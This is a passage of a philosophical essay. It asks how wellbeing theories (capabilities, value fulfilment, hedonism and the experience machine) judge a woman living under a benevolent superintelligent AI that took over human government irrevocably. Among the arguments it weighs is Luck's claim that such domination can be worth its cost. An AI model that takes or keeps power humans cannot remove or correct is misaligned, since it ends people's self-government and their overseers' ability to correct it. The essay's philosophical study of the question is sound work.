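In his Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1985) considers both people's wellbeing and their agency, meaning their pursuit of goals they have reason to value, whether or not this makes their own lives better. A woman on hunger strike for the release of political prisoners succeeds as an agent if the government frees them, although her own wellbeing suffers. For both wellbeing and agency, Sen looks at what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve, which gives four ways to judge Ana.

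| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Health, family, friends, music | Many kinds of good life, but none with a part in government |
| Agency | Clean rivers and fair courts, but not human self-government | Her book, the festival and much of her daughters' upbringing, but nothing that the AI decides |

If a goal counts as achieved only when Ana helps achieve it, she loses the rivers and the courts too. Either way, most of her losses are in the bottom row. Sen keeps agency separate from wellbeing, so he could say that she has lost a great deal without saying that her life goes much worse for her.

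The top right cell is the exception. If taking part in politics is one of the things that make a life go well, Ana lacks a freedom that bears directly on her wellbeing. In *Disability Among Equals*, Wolff (2004) includes political participation among the functionings that matter most to disabled people, along with mobility, family life and a sense of being valued. Sen deliberately did not give a definitive list of important functionings.

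### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did give one. Wolff and de-Shalit quote it in *Disadvantage*, their book about what it means to be badly off.

| Capability | What it covers, in brief | Does Ana have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Yes |
| Bodily health | Good health, food, shelter | Yes |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault | Yes |
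| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, art, worship, protected speech | Yes, but without the protection |
| Emotions | Love, grief, gratitude, justified anger | Yes |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life | Yes, in private life |
| Affiliation | Friendship, equal dignity, mutual recognition at work | Mostly |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals and nature | Yes |
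| Play | Laughter and recreation | Yes |
| Control over one's environment: political | Taking part effectively in the choices that govern one's life | No |
| Control over one's environment: material | Property, and equal access to jobs | In part |

Ana can say what she likes, but no court could protect her if the AI decided to silence her. She can own a house, though the AI allocates the land. Her standing among other people may be better than before, since nobody in the town rules anyone else.

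Political control is the only capability Ana lacks entirely. Nussbaum doesn't let her other capabilities make up for that, and Wolff and de-Shalit agree that a life lacking even one of these things is in some important sense deprived. This verdict is harsher than Hurka's, since he allows pleasure and knowledge to outweigh a loss of practical reason. But a deprived life can still be a good one. Nearly everyone who lived before the twentieth century was deprived by Nussbaum's standard, and many of them had lives well worth living.

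Wolff and de-Shalit ask what entitles a philosopher to draw up such a list, and they tested the list in 98 interviews in Israel and England. The interviewees broadly supported it, but Wolff and de-Shalit also came to think that it put too little emphasis on giving. A poor man's present to a rich friend may be of no use to the friend, but giving it matters to the poor man. Ana can go on giving presents to her friends, who need them about as little as the rich friend does. But she has no obvious way to give the AI something in return for curing her daughter.

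Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special position on the list. She thinks both must be present in all the other capabilities if people are to enjoy them in a way that fits human dignity. In her view, people who eat well but have no part in planning their diet or their health are living like infants in someone else's care. Her entry on affiliation applies the idea to work, which should let people use practical reason and recognise one another as fellow workers.

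Ana plans her own meals and can refuse an operation, so at home she is not treated like an infant. But she has no part in deciding what the schools teach, where the hospital goes or how much of the coast to leave wild. She can use her practical reason to decide how she uses each of these goods, but not to influence the terms on which she gets them. Few citizens today have much influence on such terms either, although they can join a campaign that has some chance of success.

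### If the AI does what she would have chosen

Sen accepted that no society could give each person all "the levers of control" over her own life. He thought a person could still be free when others carry out what she would have chosen. Pettit discusses two of Sen's examples in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, even though they think it would improve her chances. In the other, police officers keep the streets safe for someone who doesn't want to be mugged. If the AI keeps the river clean and Ana would have chosen a clean river, she may be free in the same indirect way.

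Pettit agrees with Sen that getting what you prefer can count as freedom even if you didn't choose it yourself, but he adds three conditions. First, you must get the result because you prefer it. If the AI cleans the river for the sake of the fish, Ana is merely lucky. Second, she must be able to get the opposite if she wants it, since otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Third, whether she gets what she wants must not depend on anyone's goodwill.

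In her private life, Ana may get whatever she wants because she wants it. One person's preference can't decide public matters, so the test there is whether the AI would follow humanity's preferences wherever they led. A very obliging AI might colonize other planets if people wanted that and leave those planets alone if they didn't. But because humans can't remove the AI, it would have to ignore them if they wanted it to go. They would get their way on everything except who rules, and only because the AI let them.

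Sen was less troubled than Pettit by dependence on goodwill. In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Begon (2015) recalls Sen's example of a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants because volunteers always help her. Sen doesn't distinguish her from a woman whose servants have to obey her orders. By that reasoning, an AI that reliably helps Ana gives her real capabilities. Begon objects that the volunteers might stop coming, and that the woman isn't treated as an agent if she has to win their favour.

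### Freedom from malaria

A different objection is that capability theorists care too much about freedom. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people who use their freedom successfully value both getting the outcome they wanted and having brought it about themselves. He thought the second sometimes matters very little. Babies benefit from food without exercising any capability, and adults benefit from the absence of malaria even if, like most of them, they did nothing to eliminate it. Cohen complained that Sen had an "athletic" picture of wellbeing, in which people benefit only from what they get through their own activity.

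Much of what the AI provides, such as clean air and peace, benefits Ana even while she is asleep, as the absence of malaria does. It would be odd to say that these things do her no good because she had no part in securing them.

Sen replied that he had never intended anything athletic, and that other people's actions can greatly increase what a person is free to do. Begon concedes more to Cohen, accepting both that freedom requires control and that people can benefit without it. On this version of the approach, a just government should promote capabilities, but they aren't a full account of wellbeing. Even a campaign against malaria needs the agreement of the people whose surroundings it will change. No individual can control a shared environment without taking control away from others, so they should decide democratically.

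An AI that eradicated malaria without asking would fail this test even if it made everyone healthier. But Begon's complaint is that such a ruler doesn't respect people's agency, which may wrong Ana without making her life worse. Anyone who wants to show that she is worse off needs a capability theory that is also a theory of wellbeing, and then has to answer Cohen.

One answer is that malaria is an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone wants it. People disagree about whether to settle other planets, and any decision will disappoint some of them. Those who lose a vote at least had a chance to persuade the others, whereas those disappointed by the AI's decision had no part in making it.

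### Benefits the ruler could withdraw

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public travel and flies the seriously ill to the best foreign hospitals. His subjects are free to refuse all of it. Pettit thinks they are much better off than before but still lack capabilities, because everything they have depends on the ruler's generosity.

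Cohen would have said that the potentate's subjects have access to these benefits simply because they have them. Pettit thinks few people would really deny that depending on the potentate makes the benefits worth less. He adds a version in which the subjects must flatter the potentate and his family to keep the benefits. Much of what makes this version repellent is the flattery, and Ana doesn't have to flatter the AI, which would treat her just as well if she insulted it.

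The potentate might also change his mind. Wolff has argued that people need secure functionings, meaning ones not exposed to exceptional risk, and he and de-Shalit make insecurity a central part of disadvantage. Wolff uses Sen's example of honey collectors in the forests of Bangladesh and West Bengal, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. The danger also harms the survivors, who live in fear, find it hard to plan ahead, and have to spend effort protecting themselves.

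By this measure Ana does better than the payroll clerk. If he lost his job he might soon have trouble paying for food, and Wolff would count that risk against him even while he is employed. The example stipulates that Ana's comfort will last. She would suffer from insecurity only if she doubted this, and her worry would then be a harm even though it was groundless.

Wolff also considers a honey collector who never learns about the tigers and lives to old age. He thinks this man is still disadvantaged, but admits that it is hard to find arguments either way. It is even harder in Ana's case, because the honey collector was in real danger, whereas the AI will never use its power against Ana. Anyone who thinks she is unfree must therefore object to the AI having that power at all.

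### Would God dominate us too?

Robert Sparrow, who made the comparison with pets, does object to the power itself. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want to have no master.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would be a master, so anyone who wants no master should hope that no such AI exists.
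4. People should therefore hope that no such AI exists.

The first two steps rely on Pettit's theory that freedom is non-domination. When a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes, the horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any time. The third step requires that the AI could interfere arbitrarily, which here means in ways that the people affected can't control. Sparrow argues that friendliness wouldn't prevent this, because a dictator who interferes only for people's own good is still a dictator. An AI might ask people what they want and listen to their answers, but people still couldn't overthrow it, which is the final check on any government.

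Ana's ruler fits this description. Luck replies that God also fits it. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks this should trouble anyone who would like God to exist, including nonbelievers.

Some people will gladly accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. Religious believers can resist the comparison, since many of them think that a creator has rightful authority over what he creates, and an AI has no such claim over the people who built it. The objection is strongest against someone who would welcome God purely because he is good and powerful. That person has to explain why a good and powerful AI is so much worse.

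Luck's own solution is to revise the first step. People should want as much freedom as they can have while a good ruler keeps the ability to step in for the right reasons. He imagines that humans become decadent and decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while one that dominated them could stop them. The second AI is clearly better, but Luck admits that it doesn't better serve the humans' interests at the time. The example shows that domination can be worth the loss to the people under it, but not that this loss is small.

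Parenthood is a better comparison for that purpose, because parents have power over their children for the children's own good. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing this power entirely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. But children need it because they can't yet look after themselves, as Luck acknowledges, and they grow out of that need. The same reason doesn't apply to Ana, who is forty-four.

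### Consent

In the chosen variant, Ana and the rest of humanity gave up control knowingly. In Pettit's theory, people can stay free under an arrangement that others run for them if they accept it because it suits them and would revise it if it stopped suiting them. Ana can't revise the handover because it was irrevocable, so her preference has not controlled the arrangement since the day she agreed to it.

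Begon is more permissive. People who choose sterilisation give up control over whether to have children in order to have other options. Capability theorists don't object to this, though they would object strongly if a government forced sterilisation on people. If Ana was equally clear-headed when she gave up her say in government, she used her freedom, and the decision is still her own even though she can't use that freedom again. Begon notes that Nussbaum is sometimes stricter and would stop people from choosing to give up certain valuable opportunities. Mill likewise denied that the principle of freedom allows people to sell themselves into slavery.

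Sterilisation also affects far less of a person's life than the handover does. It removes one option, while the handover removes every political option, including changing course when people learn something new. Sterilisation needs only one person's consent, whereas a handover would need the consent of billions. If they decided by a vote, Ana's consent could hardly count as the consent of a neighbour who voted against it.

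For Ana herself, consent may change one of Sen's four assessments. If she wanted the AI to take over, she has achieved one of her goals as an agent. But she is like a woman who decides to fast, locks the larder and throws away the key. By Sen's definition, the woman is no longer fasting once the door is locked, because she can't eat. Most people would still feel less sorry for her than for someone whose larder a stranger had locked, at least until she wanted to eat again.

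## Value fulfilment: living by one's own values

Value-fulfilment theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person lives up to and realizes what he or she values, which can differ from what he or she wants. A woman who is fasting may long for bread by the evening and still be glad that she is fasting, because she values the fast. These theorists therefore judge Ana's loss by what she cares about, whereas a capability theorist would look at the options she lacks. If what she cares about changes, she may recover some of what she has lost.

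### Wanting and valuing

Someone addicted to cigarettes may badly want one and wish she didn't. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, says that she wants to smoke but doesn't value it. To value something, she would have to like, want, love or approve of it, and also identify with that attitude over a long period. Identifying with an attitude means feeling that it is her own, being glad to have it, and treating it as a reason for what she does. A diner waiting for ketchup may, for a minute or two, want it more intensely than anything else. Desire theorists who measure a benefit by the intensity of the desire have to say that getting the ketchup does her a lot of good. Raibley disagrees, because people don't identify with a passing wish for ketchup.

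Values also involve feelings and plans. *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (Tiberius, 2014) gives the example of a woman who values being a parent. She plans her time around her daughter, enjoys being with her, is disappointed to miss a ballet recital, and thinks about how she is doing as a parent when she considers how her life is going.

Ana values most of the things she wants, but her wish for humans to govern themselves is harder to classify. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes an American who wants loggers to stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest and approves of this desire, but never acts on it. Because the desire has no effect on how the man lives, Raibley says that he doesn't value the forest in the relevant sense and is no better off if the logging stops. If Ana's concern for self-government amounts to three hours of worry a week, it may not be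 one of her values either. The worry would still be bad for her, but the failure of her hope would not be a further loss. A desire theorist would count it as one.

### How much Ana can recover

Valerie Tiberius states her theory most fully in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018). In *Books & Papers*, she says the book's main claim is that people's lives go well when they realize their "appropriate values" over time. Appropriate values suit a person's emotions, hold up when she reflects on them, and fit together well enough for her to realize them all in one life. Values that fail these tests may need to change.

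Tiberius's example is Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. If she keeps writing them, she will only be frustrated. But creativity and accomplishment are very general values, and she might realize them through another art, or by finding the creative side of something she is good at. She would then keep her deepest values but change how she pursues them.

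Ana could do something similar. She values being needed, and she will fail at this if it means having scholars depend on her book, but she already succeeds if it means being someone her daughters and her choir would miss. She might also find that what she values in self-government is deciding things with other people as an equal, which she can do on the choir's committee. Although that is a poor substitute for governing a country, few people who care about having a say have ever done so.

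Raibley's theory makes this recovery harder. He compares each person with a model agent who has values, realizes them through her own activity, and is firmly disposed to keep doing so. The closer Ana comes to this model, the better she is doing. Health and good spirits are directly good for her because they are part of what makes her likely to realize her values.

On this model, what the AI does without Ana doesn't count towards her wellbeing. She may value clean rivers, but she realizes that value only if she helps to clean them. She needn't do it alone, since Raibley requires only that a person make some contribution. Tiberius also writes of people pursuing what they value, but she doesn't require them to contribute to every success, so she can more easily count the clean rivers towards Ana's wellbeing.

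Ana must also be able to succeed in circumstances that haven't arisen but easily could. Suppose the AI considers building a dock where her friends keep their boats. If people ran the town, she could complain to the council, find a lawyer or stand for election. Under the AI, she can only ask it not to. It will probably agree, and Tiberius can then say that Ana's sailing is secure. Raibley has to add that its security depends on the AI's kindness, not on anything Ana can do. But such dependence is a matter of degree, since the payroll clerk depends on doctors and police officers. In her private life, Ana also has more health, time and energy to pursue her values than he does.

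The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. In 2013 Raibley added that a good agent changes her values in response to evidence about the world and about herself, so he too would think less of Ana if she spent forty years pursuing something she knew to be impossible. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026), they have since written a chapter together in which the basic building block of wellbeing is having values and realizing them through one's own agency. Their disagreement over Ana therefore comes from their earlier works, and their joint definition is closer to Raibley's side.

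### A parent, a scientist and an activist

How much people lose under either theory depends on what they valued before the AI took over. Ana's husband cares most about bringing up their daughters. One of her sailing friends is a fifty-two-year-old oceanographer, and an alto in her choir has campaigned for democratic causes since she was a student.

| | Tiberius | Raibley |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Loses little and has no need to revise his values | Loses little, though the AI does most of the protecting |
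| Scientist | Loses a lot, but can recover part of it through learning or teaching | Loses a lot until she has new skills as well as new interests |
| Activist | Loses most, and recovers only if she can come to care more about other things | Loses most, but can still live by her ideals |

The husband can still read to his daughters, comfort them and teach them to sail. Raibley thinks people realize the value of someone they love by nurturing and protecting them. The AI now does most of the protecting but leaves the nurturing to him. Tiberius observes that once people have children, almost all the best lives open to them are ones in which they enjoy being parents and their children are healthy and happy. The AI guarantees the children's health, which no parent could do before, so he may well be better off than he was.

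The oceanographer spent twenty-five years trying to explain how a deep current forms, and the AI worked it out in an afternoon. If curiosity drove her, she can study its explanation, and she may enjoy that more than applying for grants. If she valued making discoveries that nobody else could make, she is in a worse position than Jane, who was going to fail anyway and can only gain by changing direction. The oceanographer was succeeding, so a new direction may just return her to where she was.

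Her age also matters. Tiberius notes that someone who has practised law for twenty years can't expect as much from medical school as a young person choosing between the two careers. A student of twenty who hoped to become an oceanographer can take up the cello instead and have fifty years to get good at it. On Raibley's theory, the older woman has also lost the use of the skills, habits and contacts that made her likely to succeed. She might replace those by teaching for several years, but not just by deciding to care about teaching.

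The activist resembles Dahlia, an example from Tiberius's book discussed in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Dahlia gives all her time and money to fighting climate change. Tiberius regards this as a real sacrifice, because she gives up fulfilment over her whole life for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer isn't convinced, because if Dahlia couldn't live with herself after abandoning the cause, fighting for it may be the most fulfilling life open to her. Unlike Dahlia, who can at least do something about the climate, the activist can do nothing to bring human government back.

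But Raibley distinguishes goals, which people achieve, from ideals, which they can also exemplify. The activist can't achieve human rule, but she can settle quarrels with her neighbours by discussion and a vote rather than letting the AI settle them. This gives her some success at what she cares about most. Raibley also considers a political dissident who expects years in prison for a protest and who would stop caring about anything if she stayed at home. He accepts that protesting might be the best thing for the dissident. If the activist would also stop caring about anything once she gave up, continuing her hopeless campaign could be better for her than learning to sail.

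### Satisfaction and temperament

L. W. Sumner bases wellbeing on a person's satisfaction with her own life. In his theory of authentic happiness, as Raibley describes it, this satisfaction counts only if it is informed and autonomous. People in a totalitarian state might be pleased to have boiled grass to eat because the government has told them that foreigners have even less. Their satisfaction is uninformed, so it doesn't show that they are doing well. It would also not be autonomous if the process that produced it gave them no chance to reflect critically on that process and its results.

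In the standard case, Ana knows her situation and has had years to think about it. If she is satisfied with her life, Sumner's theory implies that she is doing well, whatever others think of her ruler.

Raibley objects that people's satisfaction changes too easily. Someone who values eating well may be content with her meals until she watches a television programme about Mediterranean cooking. Ana might likewise rate her life higher after hearing about the clerk's week and lower after reading the biography of a great reformer. It is hard to believe that her welfare changes each time. Whether she is realizing her values is a matter of fact, which the biography doesn't change unless it leads her to care about different things.

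Daniel Haybron, who devised the example of Angela's retirement, thinks doing well involves self-fulfilment, and in particular fulfilling one's emotional nature. Raibley discusses Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who sincerely prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has plenty of both, but her work makes her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could have been happy teaching or painting. Haybron thinks she is not doing well, even though she is living by her own values.

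Haybron defines happiness as a lasting emotional condition that includes good cheer, absorption in what one is doing, and being at ease with oneself. Ana has all of these most of the time, so his verdict on her should be favourable. Someone who feels fully alive only in a crisis, or when other people depend on her, would do much worse in the same town.

Raibley draws a slightly different lesson from Claudia's case. He thinks her values should fit her emotional nature because a person whose values and feelings conflict is not functioning well as an agent. On either view, people can gain only so much by revising their values. The activist can't solve her problem by deciding to value beekeeping if keeping bees bores her.

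### Can people get over it?

Suppose that after two miserable years she comes to love beekeeping and hardly thinks about politics any more. If she is now doing as well as she ever was, it seems that the AI has done her no lasting harm and would have done her none at all if she had taken up beekeeping on the first day. Any ruler could then answer a complaint by advising people to care about something else.

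Tiberius can't entirely avoid this conclusion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports her view that under certain conditions even a slave's life could go well for him. She can often criticise such a person's values, but only from within, for example by showing that they interfere with other things he cares about. Raibley's treatment of the rainforest makes the problem worse. If people value only what guides their conduct, the more completely the AI prevents political action, the fewer people will have political values to frustrate.

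Part of the answer is that giving up a value differs from replacing it. In the simplest version of the values-based theory that Raibley describes, a person gains when she realizes a value and loses when she fails to, in proportion to how much it matters to her. Suppose the activist gives politics a weight of 9, her brother 6 and the choir 3.

| Stage | Politics | Brother and choir | Beekeeping | Total |
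|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her campaigns succeed | +9 | +9 | – | 18 |
| The AI takes over | −9 | +9 | – | 0 |
| She stops caring about politics | – | +9 | – | 9 |
| She takes up bees, which matter 4 to her | – | +9 | +4 | 13 |

When the activist stops caring about politics, she recovers half of what she lost, because she is no longer failing. To recover the other half, she has to find something that matters to her as much as politics did, and succeed at it. Raibley prefers to compare a person overall with his model agent rather than add up a sum, but someone who succeeds at important things also does better on that comparison than someone who has merely stopped failing. Even if the activist returns to 18, she has still had two bad years.

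Many people would never get that far. Tiberius says that changing one's values is hard, and that if Jane is never going to give up her dream of being a writer, a friend who tries to talk her out of it might do no good. Tiberius's most difficult case is Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church condemns the relationships he may want. A friend outside the church might tell him to join another one, but he may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned for it, and the advice might convince him that his friend has never understood his faith. Political convictions can be held as deeply. The activist met most of her friends through campaigning and may lose them if she gives it up.

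She might also stop caring about politics without starting to care about anything else. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that severe depression is hard for Tiberius's theory to explain, because someone who values nothing has no values she could fail to fulfil, but her life is plainly going badly. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, reply that a theory based on people's goals can explain such cases if it draws on psychology. Raibley answers more directly that a person without values is nothing like a flourishing agent, so on his theory an activist who has merely become numb has not recovered.

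How people adapt is therefore what matters. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation covers many processes, some good for people and some bad, and that support from others plays an important part. The activist has adapted in one of the better ways if her friends help her to find work she loves, but not if she has only learned not to hope. She might complain equally little in both cases.

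These replies let Tiberius and Raibley say that the AI harmed the activist and the oceanographer, and probably Ana. They don't help with Ana's grandchildren, who will never have valued self-government and so have nothing to give up. The theory implies that the grandchildren are worse off only if the best lives open to them contain less fulfilment than the best lives they could have had in a world that people ran. Tiberius thinks that people usually have many roughly equally good lives open to them, so they could lose some of these and still have others about as good. But the grandchildren would be worse off if most people, by temperament, need something the AI's world can't supply, such as real responsibility for others. They might then be restless without knowing why, as Claudia might be if she had never heard of teaching or painting.

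## Does anything beyond experience matter?

If Ana's grandchildren never feel restless, a hedonist will say that nothing is missing from their lives. Many philosophers disagree, and they usually argue from an imaginary machine that Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Until about 2010, most people who wrote about the machine thought the argument had refuted hedonism.

### The experience machine

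Nozick's experience machine can give people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She forgets that she plugged in. Everyone else can plug in too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years, but in *The Examined Life* (1989) she plugs in for life, and the machines belong to friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in.

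As Bramble sets out the argument, hedonism implies that plugging into the experience machine would be best for a person, since no ordinary life could be as pleasant. But plugging in wouldn't be best for her, so hedonism is false. The argument works equally well against any theory on which only mental states affect wellbeing. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, calls these theories experientialist.

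Hawkins also points out that the argument shows less than people often suppose. Life in the machine may not be the best life, but it could still be a good one, and better than the real life of a homeless orphan with no prospects. So someone who rejects hedonism can say that Ana may have lost something she doesn't feel, but would need a further argument to show that she has lost much.

### What Ana has and the machine's user lacks

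Ana's husband and daughters are real people who love her, and when she seems to be sailing, she really is on the water. In the standard case she isn't wrong about anything important, but she lacks influence.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. The first is that people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Ana really does write her history and bring up her daughters. She can't govern, but she isn't deceived about that. The second is that people want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick thought that someone in a tank isn't any kind of person: "there is no way he is". Ana's friends could easily say what she is like.

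Nozick's other reason was that the machine cuts people off from reality. In 1989 he wrote that contact with reality includes having beliefs and emotions about real things, which Ana has, but also altering reality and "creating new actuality ourselves". She can change her garden and the choir's programme, but not the laws or how the coast is used. This is the only one of Nozick's objections that clearly counts against her life, and it is a matter of degree, since the payroll clerk can't do much about the coast either.

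*An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate* (Agheli, 2020) describes two other machines that Nozick imagined. One is the result machine, which Ana's ruler resembles. The other is the transformation machine, which turns its users into whatever person they want to be. In the shaped-wants variant, the AI is like a transformation machine whose settings Ana didn't choose.

The deceived variant is closer to the experience machine, because Ana enjoys a success that she hasn't had. But most of her beliefs about her own life are still true, so her situation is more like the everyday deceptions that philosophers also use against hedonism. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a person's supposed friends secretly despise him, whereas Ana's friends are sincere.

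### Two lives that feel the same

People may refuse to plug in for reasons that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Hawkins says she would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this even if knowing did her no good. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, therefore drops the question of whether anyone would plug in, and compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) summarise the argument as follows:

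1. A and B have identical experiences, but B is in an experience machine. A has more wellbeing than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A doesn't have more wellbeing than B.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Nobody cares about B or depends on him, so his absence from the real world harms no one else. Lin thinks the argument gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively refute it.

The deceived Ana fits this test well because we can compare her with an Ana who has the same beliefs in a world where they are true. Their weeks feel the same, so anyone who thinks the deceived Ana is worse off rejects hedonism.

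The standard case is harder to test, because Ana knows that an AI rules. A woman whose life felt the same as Ana's in a world run by people would have to wrongly believe that an AI had taken over. She would spend three hours a week worrying about a loss that never happened, while scholars she didn't know about relied on her book. Hawkins uses four lives of this kind to separate the idea that people are better off when the facts are as they want from the idea that they are better off when they know the facts. Critics of hedonism often confuse the two.

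| Ana's life | Who rules | Who she thinks rules | Hedonist's score | If only the facts she wants matter | If only knowing the facts matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable life in a human-run world | Humans | Humans | 386 | Better | Better |
| Deceived variant | AI | Humans | 386 | Worse | Worse |
| Standard case | AI | AI | 334 | Worse | Better |
| Mistaken about an AI takeover | Humans | AI | 334 | Better | Worse |

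People who feel sorry for the deceived Ana may be responding to her ignorance rather than to the loss of human control. If so, their reaction doesn't count against the standard case, in which she isn't ignorant. To show that control matters in itself, they would have to think that Ana is better off when she mistakenly believes that an AI rules than when she believes it correctly, but few people would envy the mistaken Ana.

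Another example involves no deception. Suppose Ana is alone at sea with a broken radio when the AI takes over. Her days feel the same before and after. If losing human control is bad for her in itself, her life became worse the day the AI took over. Many people would say her life became worse if her husband had died that day, even though she hadn't heard. It is less natural to say so about a change of government, even a permanent one.

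Bramble thinks Lin's comparison weakens Nozick's objection, because he finds it much more plausible that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that plugging in would be best for someone. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer the real life because it contributes more to the world, which makes it morally better but not necessarily better for the person living it. Lin can answer them by stipulating that nobody depends on B. That answer doesn't work for Ana's book, because being useful to other people is what she lacks.

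In an experiment by Rowland, more than 90 per cent of participants said that a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls describe another difficulty, the "freebie problem". Choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who thinks reality is almost certainly worthless should choose it, just as she would accept a free lottery ticket. Lin avoids part of this problem by asking which life is better rather than which one to choose.

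The same problem arises when people compare Ana with someone equally comfortable in a human-run world. Choosing self-government would then mean giving up no comfort, so it would be odd to turn it down. It would be more revealing to have people choose between Ana's present week, worth 334 points, and a week in a human-run world worth only 300. Someone who chose the 300-point week would be giving up pleasure for self-government, though perhaps for moral reasons.

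### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. The other 13 are a problem for desire theorists, who seem to have to say that the machine would be good for anyone who really wants it. Nozick disagreed, because he thought contact with reality was important whether or not people wanted it. He would not have accepted that Ana's husband loses nothing simply because he doesn't care.

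Of the students who chose reality, 34 per cent ignored some part of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down, according to Lorenzo Buscicchi's review of the experiments in *The Experience Machine* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers did no better in a study by Löhr (2018), *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others misimagined the case in some way. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Readers can just as easily misimagine Ana's world by picturing an AI that will one day turn on her.

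In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. A blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), quotes part of his wording: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was. We apologize." They could return to their real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation. When De Brigard suggested that their real life was bad, only 3 of 24 students chose to return to it. In a neutral version, where he said only that their real life was quite unlike the one they knew, 59 per cent preferred to stay connected.

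De Brigard explains this by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people would keep whichever life they already have, their refusal to plug in is poor evidence that they value reality. He defends a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), adding that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users spend much of their time there with real people, so the company may attract them as much as the illusion does.

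The figure of 3 in 24 is weak evidence. The sample was tiny, and most people would hesitate to leave a decent life for a bad one whether or not they were biased. Leaving the machine also meant that participants would lose everyone they knew, and Basil Smith's experiments suggest that this loss accounts for some of the apparent bias. When he gave a more varied group in two countries a neutral version that put more emphasis on having to start life again, 71 per cent chose to stay. Hawkins adds that De Brigard's machine had given people ordinary lives, with bad parts as well as good. Their wish to stay shows that they didn't think life in a machine was terrible, but it doesn't show that they thought it was the best life, which is what Nozick asked about.

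Status quo bias could still affect how people judge Ana. Everyone who considers her world today would have to give up human rule to live in it. Her grandchildren might be just as reluctant to replace the AI, the only ruler they had known, with a parliament.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. About 55 per cent of the 77 students thought he should connect permanently, but a majority that small in so few people could easily be due to chance. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

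An earlier version of this test, from 2011, is particularly relevant to Ana because students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations. In the later version, students were told that people only seemed to do so. About 60 per cent of 124 students favoured the machine when the decisions were real, compared with 55 per cent when they weren't. The difference is too small to show that real decisions made the machine more attractive, though one might have expected a large effect.

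Replacing the machine with a pill changed people's answers more. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would make them feel much better without changing what they perceived. Buscicchi objects that the pill raises a different question, whether feelings should be appropriate to the situation. That is a fair criticism of using the result to defend hedonism. But Ana's life is more like taking the pill than entering the machine, since she keeps her friends and surroundings, so the result suggests that her life lacks much of what people dislike about the machine. It doesn't show that they would accept her powerlessness, because people who take the pill keep whatever influence they had.

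Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which a machine gives every sentient being pure pleasure and no other experiences. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about. The students may have been judging what should become of the world rather than how well each life would go for the person living it. People are likely to confuse these two questions again when they hear that everyone on Earth lives as Ana does.

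### Is wellbeing all in the mind?

Other researchers have studied how people use words such as "happy" and "doing well". In an early survey by Haybron, participants read about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is a catastrophe. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, a blog post about the survey, they said he was happy but did not have wellbeing. Haybron's own summary, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, describes the methods as primitive, but the result suggests that ordinary people aren't hedonists about wellbeing.

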